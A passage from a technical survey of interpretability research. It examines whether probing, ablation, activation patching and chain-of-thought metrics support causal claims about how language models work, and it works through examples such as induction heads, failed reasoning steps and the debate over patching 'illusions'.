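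Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the damage in the table follows the same order as the number of directions removed, so it partly reflects how much of the activation they deleted. Subtracting the damage caused by removing directions at random moves grammatical relations from most important to fourth and raises the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to about 0.6. With only six properties, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear exception is enough to show that a model need not use information that a probe can detect.

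The original removal method did poorly in a later test. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the random control and found that random removal did more damage than the original method in two of three cases. This didn't happen with either of two newer methods, which remove a property more precisely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, still advise caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

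### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. One proposed explanation involves induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in the text, the head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears.

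In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error, within a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

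Olsson and colleagues warned that something else could cause both changes. For example, a model might learn at that point to combine its layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They therefore altered the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into the key, the vector it uses to decide which tokens to attend to:

new key at position j = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

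For each head, the model learns a number s between 0 and 1. This lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier than before.

The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small models built only from attention layers, induction heads supplied almost all of the in-context learning. This strongly supported the proposed explanation, at least for those models and that measure. They had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

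Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, extended the ablations to 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They measured in-context learning by accuracy on a new question after ten worked examples.

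Removing induction heads lowered this accuracy more than removing random heads did, which seemed to confirm the original explanation. But induction and function-vector scores are correlated. Although few heads ranked in the top 2% on both, function-vector heads typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. So Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads again while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. The first ablation had removed some heads with both properties, which made induction appear responsible for their effect.

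The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on answers and chose induction heads by where they attend. They limited this advantage by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another. The result also depends on model size. In their smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

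The ranking reversed under the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the advantage in predicting later tokens. In the larger models, induction heads mattered more for this advantage, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement came from using the term "in-context learning" for two different outcomes.

Induction heads may also matter during training, an effect that ablating them in a finished model can't detect. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require blocking induction heads during training, much as the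 2023 experiment blocked the early rise in class selectivity.

Recent ablations mostly support this division between the two kinds of head. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than removing induction heads did in all three models. Removing induction heads impaired the prediction of later tokens more in two of them. Induction heads can still be essential when the task depends on repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced two models to chance performance on artificial sequences, while removing random heads had little effect.

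Even for copying, a few heads may not be the whole mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five identified induction heads accounted for 60.8% of one model's ability to copy repeated random tokens. Other heads in the same group served as backups, though each had almost no effect alone. Joshi and colleagues note that an ablation that changes a behavior does not show that the behavior is located in only one part of the network.

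*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested copying by correlation and by intervention. Across eight small models, those with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but the rank correlation of 0.57 was not statistically significant. Removing the top induction head had a significant effect in three of the models and a weak or insignificant one in the GPT-2 family. Removing the same layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately, did at least as much damage.

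## Which measures of a model's written reasoning survive an intervention?

A chain of thought is easier to measure than a network's activations because it is already text. Researchers can count its words, label its steps, draw it as a graph or ask another model to grade it, so new metrics are easy to invent. *ARBOR* (2026) lists several for spotting bad reasoning. One counts how many more times a model solves the problem after its first correct answer, and another counts words that signal a switch to a new line of thought. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes others computed from graphs or trees of the reasoning steps.

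The first evidence for a measure of written reasoning is usually that it predicts correct answers. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, trains a network to predict from a graph of the reasoning whether the final answer is right. It concludes that reasoning quality depends on how the steps are organized as well as whether they are correct. But harder questions could lead to both more tangled graphs and more wrong answers.

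Difficulty can also confound the link between accuracy and anything else that hard questions bring out, such as length, checking, doubt and changes of approach. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of coding agents, failed runs were longer overall, but not when compared with successful runs on the same task. *AbductionBench* (2026) found more backtracking, uncertainty and branching around the middle of incorrect chains than of correct ones, averaged over eight models. However, it compared chains within each dataset, where questions can still differ in difficulty.

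### A score that depends on the question

Difficulty can also enter through a metric's formula. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, proposed a "fidelity" score for the reasoning a model does internally, whether or not it writes anything down. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered 61% of 500 school math problems correctly. The score is

F = 0.35 × stability + 0.35 × alignment + 0.30 × efficiency

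Stability is how similar the model's activations are across two runs on the same problem. Alignment compares the number of steps the problem should need with the number of layers where activations change sharply. Efficiency compares the same number of steps with an estimate of how much of its depth the network uses.

Sahoo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.21 between fidelity and correctness, meaning higher fidelity went with more errors. But they also report that higher fidelity predicts correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.78.

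When one of the two variables is simply right or wrong, the correlation is

r = (m₁ − m₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / σ

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the right and wrong answers, p is the share that are right, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. So r is negative only if wrong answers have the higher average. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.78, right answers usually score higher.

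A few extreme scores could pull the averages one way while most pairs go the other way. But the paper also gives a rank correlation ρ, which depends only on the order of the scores, and it is −0.21 as well. If there are few ties, ρ and AUROC are two ways of writing the same quantity:

ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

With p = 0.61, an AUROC of 0.78 implies a rank correlation of +0.47, and a rank correlation of −0.21 implies an AUROC of 0.38. Reversing the score's sign would raise that AUROC only to 0.62.

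Sahoo and colleagues blame the conflict on the threshold they use to classify answers, but neither statistic depends on a threshold. The reported averages, 0.79 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, would make the correlation strongly positive and require a standard deviation of at least 0.11 over all 500 problems, but the paper gives 0.09. An appendix gives the correlation as −0.27 in one place and −0.31 in another. Some of these figures must be wrong, and without the individual scores a reader can't tell whether fidelity is higher for right answers or for wrong ones.

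The formula suggests that problem difficulty alone could produce a negative correlation between fidelity and accuracy. A layer counts as changing sharply if its change is in the top quarter for that problem, so a network with 28 layers always has about seven such layers. The depth estimate also barely varied. Alignment and efficiency therefore depend almost entirely on how many steps the problem needs. Going from a two-step problem to a seven-step one adds about 0.22 to F, whatever the model does. Sahoo and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower on problems with more steps.

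### Counting failed steps

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for question difficulty by comparing different answers to the same question. They had each of ten reasoning models generate 16 chains of thought per question for 300 competition math problems and 198 graduate-level science questions.

They measured each chain's length and its review ratio, the share of the text that checks or restates earlier work. They also introduced the failed-step fraction. To compute it, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each chain into a graph with one node per reasoning step, and to color a node pink if it belonged to a failed attempt and blue otherwise. Then

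failed-step fraction = pink nodes / all nodes

A step counts as failed if the model abandoned that line of reasoning. If a chain has 20 steps and five of them failed, the fraction of failed steps is 0.25. A chain can have no failed steps and still end in a wrong answer.

For each question, Feng and colleagues subtracted the metric's average from each chain's value, did the same for correctness, and correlated the remainders. In most models, shorter chains and chains with less review were more often right, although Claude's math chains were more often right when they contained more review. A lower failed-step fraction correlated with higher accuracy in all ten models, on math and science. The correlations were clearest on the harder math problems.

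Comparing chains that answer the same question gives much better evidence than a correlation across different questions, but those chains can still differ for other reasons. For nine of the models, the 16 chains came from four temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Temperature could affect both the number of failed attempts and the accuracy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the failed-step fraction also predicted accuracy for Claude, which ran at a single temperature. Chance could also contribute, because a model that happens to begin with a good idea will tend to abandon fewer attempts and get the right answer, even if the abandoned attempts do no harm.

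### Choosing a chain with fewer failures

Feng and colleagues describe two experiments in a section called "From Correlation to Causality". In the first, they generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. Selecting answers this way raised accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, by roughly 5 to 13 points over choosing at random. It also helped every model on the science questions. Choosing the shortest answer, or the one with the least review, usually helped less.

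This selection test uses a metric to choose one of 64 existing answers, and doesn't change how many failed steps any of them contains. The paper nonetheless calls the test a "causal probe" and concludes that the failed-step fraction is "the strongest metric that holds causally".

The invented group could run the same test on its eight training runs. A run chosen at random has an average accuracy of 73%, while one chosen from those with the highest S averages 76%. The gain is three points both in the model where S raises accuracy and in the one where it has no effect. Selection estimates P(Y | S = 0.65), the accuracy of runs that happen to have a high S, which the group could have got from its original table. Choosing one of the slowest runs would work equally well, because the new method takes longer per step.

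In Feng and colleagues' test, the candidates all answer the same question, so the gain can't come from differences in difficulty, but it could come from some attempts having a lucky start. Suppose half of a model's attempts begin with a good idea, contain few failed steps and are right 80% of the time, while the other half contain many failed steps and are right 40% of the time. Choosing the attempt with the fewest failed steps raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, even if failed steps are only a symptom of a bad start.

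Feng and colleagues did intervene on the rule for choosing an answer. Their experiment shows that the rule they tested improves accuracy, which is useful to anyone with enough compute to generate 64 answers. Such rules can also fail on other data. On a different set of math problems, choosing the Qwen models' shortest answers reduced accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that those models had seen the problems in training.

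### Deleting the failures

The second experiment changes the reasoning itself. Feng and colleagues took 80 incorrect chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, and found the first and last failed branch in each. They cut each chain off at the end of the branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. These are the percentages of continuations that reached the right answer:

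| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias later reasoning, even after the model has abandoned them.

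The deletion also shortened the text, removed any useful work in the branch, and returned the model to an earlier point in its reasoning. The last change is a particular problem because every chain in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer. In chains chosen that way, the chance of recovery tends to fall as the chain goes on, so a model should do better from an earlier point whatever the deleted text contained.

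Suppose a model has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer when it begins some stretch of reasoning. The stretch is equally likely to raise that chance to 80% or lower it to 20%, so on average it does no harm. But the chance fell in four out of five of the chains that end up wrong, so their average chance after the stretch is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. Deleting the stretch from these chains brings the average back to 50%, an apparent gain of 18 points. Deleting it from chains that ended up right would lower their average from 68% to 50%.

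Feng and colleagues edited only incorrect chains, and they did not delete equally long stretches without failures for comparison. Without either control, some or all of the gain could come from returning to an earlier point in the chain.

The summaries help a little, because they leave the model at the earlier point but remind it of the failed attempt. In three of the four comparisons, the model kept more than 80% of the gain. For the first failed branch in GPT-oss-120B, though, the summary cut the gain from 8.4 points to 1.5. This suggests that a failed attempt can mislead this model even when it takes up little space, although an inserted summary might also disrupt the model in another way. The experiment makes it plausible that failed branches do harm but doesn't establish how much.

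### Changing one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, built an intervention into the metric itself. To test a step, they slightly change the numbers in it, cut the chain off immediately afterwards and add "The final result is". They then record how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached at the end of its full chain, and compare this with the probability when the step is unchanged. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The "true-thinking score" averages the sizes of the two effects:

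TTS = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Both effects are needed because one step can compensate for a change in another. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are not. The first effect alone would suggest that the step hardly matters. Averaging the two effects gives the step a score of (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255.

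By this measure, many steps have almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these decorative steps were passages in which the model appeared to check its own work.

Zhao and colleagues then deleted steps and asked Nemotron3-Super-120B to answer from what remained. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The comparison removes the same share of steps in both cases, a control that Feng and colleagues' edit lacked.

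After training on 300 of these shortened chains, a smaller model still scored 88% on MATH, while its average reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. That is a reduction of a third. The paper reports it as 66%, which is about the share that remained.

The score measures a step's influence on the answer, not its value, so a mistake that leads the model to a wrong answer gets a high score. A low score can also be misleading, because a step that chooses a plan may matter only through the steps that follow it, and cutting the chain off right after that step hides its effect. The model may also ignore a number it notices is wrong, even though it would have used the right one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal routes and describe it as a probe, not a definitive test.

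Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* They studied models that take an image of a scene as input, write out their reasoning and then choose an action, such as a driving maneuver. When they replaced the model's reasoning with an incorrect version but kept the same image, its F1 score for navigation decisions, which accounts for both missed decisions and false alarms, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

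The written reasoning clearly affects what these models do, but that doesn't mean it helps them, since a model that follows mistaken reasoning might have done well without any. Models that chose the action first and explained it afterwards performed better than those that reasoned first. Lin and colleagues note that the two groups were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order.

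### Concepts that appear in both places

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its activations. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Each time, a network called a sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at the point where the model gives its answer into a small number of active features. The researchers treat each feature as a concept and calculate three scores for the overlap between the two sets of concepts.

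A high overlap might seem to show that the written reasoning reflects what the model relies on when it answers directly. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the shared concepts from the activations in the direct pass and measured the drop in the probability of the answer:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared concepts removed)

They did this for five models on four sets of questions. The overlap scores were only weakly related to Δp, with average rank correlations of about 0.0 to 0.2. Questions with above-average overlap had an above-average drop about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of logic questions, the main overlap score averaged 0.91 out of 1, but removing the shared concepts lowered the answer's probability by only 0.15.

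The shared concepts mattered in many cases. For Qwen3-8B on easy science questions, removing them lowered the probability by about 0.94, compared with 0.18 for the same number of randomly chosen concepts from the direct pass. But removing the same number of the most active concepts also lowered it by about 0.94, so it is unclear how much being shared matters beyond being strongly active.

Some of the weak correlations may be due to a ceiling effect. In that set, at least half of the drops were close to 1, which leaves little variation for an overlap score to predict. A ceiling effect can't explain the result for Llama on the logic questions, where the drops were much smaller and the correlations were still below 0.1.

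Δp is a limited measure of faithful reasoning. Its main version changes the pass in which the model answers without writing any reasoning, so it shows which concepts the direct answer depends on, not whether the written steps produced the later answer. Wang and colleagues obtained similar drops when they removed the concepts after the model had written its reasoning. For one model on one dataset, they also found that Δp had correlations of about 0.1 with faithfulness tests that alter or cut the written reasoning, and 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn what a step relies on. A chain could therefore look faithful under one intervention and unfaithful under another, because each changes something different.

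An intervention can also be narrower than the metric that prompted it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) finds that several properties of a graph of the model's internal computation differ between correct and incorrect arithmetic steps. In one example, the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with multiplication, and the model corrected its mistake. This is good evidence that a weak multiplication signal contributed to that error, but it doesn't show that the graph properties cause errors in general.

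### Training a habit into a model

The experiments so far change a chain that a model has already written. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) instead changed a model's reasoning habits before it wrote anything. They first trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, such as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 to make 32. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

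Qwen also checked its work and backtracked more often. With only two models, that could easily have been a coincidence, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. So Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples of Countdown reasoning, generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed backtracking either alone or together with checking, setting subgoals or working backward from the target. When they then repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance.

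Two controls tested whether longer answers were enough. One used examples with no reasoning, and the other used examples with meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning. With either set, Llama reached only 30% to 35%, about the same as without any preparation. Gandhi and colleagues also tried examples that showed the chosen behaviors but ended in wrong answers. These worked as well as examples with correct answers, so Llama didn't need to see correct solutions to improve.

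This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that more review usually goes with lower accuracy. Both can be true, because a model may backtrack mainly when its reasoning has gone wrong. Suppose half of its attempts reach a dead end, and backtracking rescues half of those. The attempts that don't reach a dead end involve no backtracking and are right 90% of the time. Chains with backtracking are then right only 50% of the time, but preventing the model from backtracking would lower its overall accuracy from 70% to 45%.

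Gandhi and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they chose which behaviors to put into the examples and ruled out length and correct answers as explanations. But it doesn't completely isolate the behaviors. Unlike the filler text, Claude's examples also showed Llama what sensible Countdown reasoning looks like, including how to lay out the arithmetic and try different combinations. A closer control would use equally fluent attempts at the game that never backtrack or check. The experiment also provides little evidence about the other three behaviors on their own, since every set of examples with chosen behaviors included backtracking.

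## When does an intervention fail to settle the question?

The examples that taught Llama to backtrack also taught it other things about playing Countdown. A clean test of S would be even harder. Like most diagnostic metrics, S summarizes many weights or activations, so the invented group can change S only by changing some of them, and many different changes produce the same S.

Suppose S is the average of two scores, one from the network's early layers and one from its late layers. Each 0.1 added to the early score raises accuracy by two points, and each 0.1 added to the late score lowers it by one. The group could raise S from 0.40 to 0.60 in any of these ways:

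| Change in early score | Change in late score | Change in S | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +8 points |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +2 points |
| 0 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −4 points |

The effect of setting S to 0.60 therefore has no single value until the group specifies how it will do so.

In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong uses the example of total cholesterol, which includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two patients can have the same total but different amounts of each, so even a perfectly randomized trial of total cholesterol would have an ambiguous result. Statistical adjustment doesn't help, because changing the total while holding LDL fixed means changing HDL. A researcher can study LDL and HDL separately, but Dong doesn't recommend always using the finest variables, since broad ones are easier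 to measure and may be good enough if their parts have similar effects.

### Changing more than the metric

Even if S has one well-defined effect, the group's way of changing S might also affect accuracy in ways that don't involve S. Philosophers call this a fat-handed intervention. Dong discusses trials that reduce obesity through either diet or exercise. If exercise also prolongs life in other ways, the exercise trial will show a larger benefit than the diet trial, even if obesity itself has the same effect on mortality in both.

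A regularizer, which is a penalty added to the training loss, can be fat-handed too. Suppose the group uses one to lower S while training with its new method, and gets these invented results:

| Training | S | Training loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.60 | 0.10 | 76 |
| Method with penalty | 0.40 | 0.35 | 70 |
| Method with penalty, twice as many steps | 0.40 | 0.10 | 76 |

The penalty on S also slowed learning, so the second network had not finished training when its accuracy was first measured. Once it had, its accuracy was back to 76% even though S was still 0.40. The first two rows therefore don't show that the whole six-point gain is due to S.

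The longer run doesn't completely settle the matter. If low S itself slowed learning, then S does affect accuracy for a fixed number of steps, and the extra steps hid that effect. The group could try to measure the side effect separately by slowing training to the same extent without changing S and seeing how much accuracy falls. It could also lower S in another way that is unlikely to have the same side effects.

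Changes to a model's input can also be fat-handed. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) describes a test of whether a model responds to the spatial relation between objects. If the researcher changes the relation along with the number, identity and layout of the objects, a change in the model's answer could come from any of them. The paper recommends making the smallest possible change and specifying what it alters and what it preserves.

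### States that no input produces

Researchers have much finer control inside a trained network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes three kinds of intervention: setting a neuron to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler function, and patching. In activation patching, researchers save an activation from one run and insert it into another. For example, they might save one component's output while a language model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then substitute it for that component's output when the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

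None of these interventions involves retraining, so they can't slow learning, but they can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Suppose two units always have the same activation as each other, either 9 or 11. Setting one of them to zero moves it much further than any input would, so performance might collapse even if the difference between 9 and 11 doesn't matter. Setting the unit to its average of 10 is a smaller change, but 10 never occurs either. Patching in the unit's activation from another run uses a value that does occur, but can still create the pair (9, 11), which no input produces.

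*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly. The researchers patched the network and a simple algorithm for the same task in corresponding places, and the two outputs agreed 81.25% of the time. In one of the disagreements, the patch had put the network in a state that no input could produce. Such a disagreement is evidence against the claim that the network follows the algorithm under every intervention, but it provides little evidence about how the network handles real inputs.

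Researchers sometimes corrupt a prompt to see which components restore the right answer. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that some ways of corrupting the prompt push activations outside their normal range and produce misleading patching scores.

### Components that share a job

An intervention can also have no effect on the output even though the component matters. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the information a model needs. Removing either one alone does not change the output, because the other still supplies that information. A researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, but removing both would make the model fail.

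Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and others showing that some components in real language models are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable an earlier one. One well-studied case is a task in which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and others found attention heads that copy this name to the end of the sentence, along with backup heads that do a similar job.

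Patching one component at a time can also miss an effect that several components produce together. To choose the right name, GPT-2 uses a signal about which of the two names came first. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for this signal in the attention heads of layer 8. They measured interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that the proposed explanation predicts. It was 0% for each head alone, so testing only single heads would have suggested that the signal wasn't there. Accuracy was less than 20% for the two most important heads together and about 48% for the layer's full attention output.

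Backups also limit what a successful patch can show. As Joshi and colleagues point out, patching can establish that changing a component is enough to change the output, but not that the component is necessary.

The invented group could run into a version of this problem if it forces S down during training. If accuracy stays at 76%, the network may have learned to reach it in another way, and S could still be the reason for the gain when S is left alone.

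### Patching through an unused route

Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can produce the expected effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three activations and then adds them up with different weights:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input affects the output only through the third activation. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

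Researchers often patch a direction in the space of activations, which can combine many units. If a and b are the activations from two runs and v is a direction of length one, patching from the first run into the second gives

b + (a·v − b·v)v

Input 5 gives activations (5, 0, 5), and input 1 gives (1, 0, 1). Patching the first run into the second along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch also switches on h₂, which is 0 in both runs. Judging by the output alone, this direction looks as good as h₃.

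To see whether this happens in practice, Makelov and colleagues looked for the name-position signal in GPT-2's layer 8. They searched automatically for the direction whose patch best switched the model from the right name to the wrong one. They ran one search in the layer's MLP block and another in the residual stream, the running total of everything the layers have added so far.

They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. The MLP block has 3,072 internal activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions inside it can't affect the output. For the residual stream, they treated a direction as disconnected if it had no effect on three of the name-copying heads.

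| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, so removing more than 100% of it means the model scores the wrong name higher. The residual stream direction passes both checks, since its effect barely depends on the disconnected part and patching the whole stream has a similar effect. The MLP direction fails both, and patching the entire MLP block slightly increases the preference for the right name, so the block doesn't seem to carry the signal in normal use. Makelov and colleagues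 also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

They also found directions in a larger model that changed its answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

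### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Real activations often vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, so they see these results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test for illusions is faulty, because h₃ in the small network would fail it. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the second part in the patching formula changes the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

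That calculation leaves out a step in which Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length one before patching. Rescaling makes the activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and restores the full output of 5, so h₃ passes, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that this step would make the problem worse. But the misleading direction passes too, because only one direction affects this network's output, and h₃ and the misleading direction are the same once their disconnected parts are removed. The test therefore can't distinguish them here, though it can in GPT-2, where the MLP block has hundreds of output dimensions.

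Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP direction had enough effect to need explaining, since it switched only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find the signal, and point out that a preference can halve without changing any answers. For example, if the probability a model gives one name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost about half its preference but still gives the same answer. But Makelov and colleagues had already argued that even a partial shift matters, because several components often contribute to the same signal. GPT-2 typically favors the right name by about 33 to 1, so one component can have a large effect without switching the answer.

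The experiment on facts is weaker. Makelov and colleagues searched for a new direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just insert one memorized answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Although they disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word, both groups found the name-position signal in the residual stream around layer 8 and little of it in the MLP blocks. A reader who saw only the first row of the table would have looked for the signal in the wrong place.

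An automatic search makes this mistake more likely because it selects directions for their effect on the output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that current methods directly optimize interchange accuracy, which compares only the final answers and does not test the algorithm that is supposed to produce them.

### Effects that depend on the prompts

A patching result is usually an average over a set of prompts. If a patch switches the answer on 90% of prompts with one wording and 10% with another, its average effect is 90% in a study that uses only the first wording and 50% in a study that uses both equally. Both averages are correct, but the first study alone is not enough to support a claim about what the component does in general.

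Joshi and colleagues cite several results that did not generalize. Edits to a model's knowledge can disappear when someone paraphrases the question, and a circuit (a group of components that seems to perform a task) can stop explaining the behavior on different inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar problems with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. The effect depends heavily on the prompts, the layer, the steering strength and the type of model.

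The researcher's other choices can matter just as much. Lan and colleagues note that measuring a patch by its effect on probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components look most important. They also describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

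An effect can be real even if it occurs only under certain conditions. Dong argues, for example, that biodiversity may stabilize ecosystems where species interact in similar ways, though perhaps not everywhere. Similarly, a component could explain how a model completes one type of sentence without explaining how it handles names in general.

### What patching and ablation assume

Each of these failures breaks an identification assumption, but interpretability researchers rarely list their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, set out three for activation patching and three for using ablation to test whether a model relies on a property that a probe can read:

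| Method | Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Circuit completeness | The chosen components include every route by which the model produces the behavior |
| Patching | Pathway exclusivity | The patch doesn't switch on a route that is normally inactive |
| Patching | Metric sufficiency | The measured output reflects the behavior that the claim is about |
| Ablation | Causal locality | The property is in a few units or a small part of the activation space |
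| Ablation | Intervention completeness | The ablation removes all information about the property |
| Ablation | Behavioral sufficiency | The change in behavior comes from losing the property and not from other damage |

Backup heads violate circuit completeness, the MLP direction violates pathway exclusivity, and a signal that several heads carry together violates causal locality. Lin and Liu don't present their list as complete. It could also include the assumptions that the intervention keeps the network in a normal state and that its effect holds beyond the prompts tested.

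Their main complaint is that researchers report a successful test as if it established these assumptions. A large patching effect, for example, shows that the patch changed the output, but the change could have come through a route the model does not normally use.

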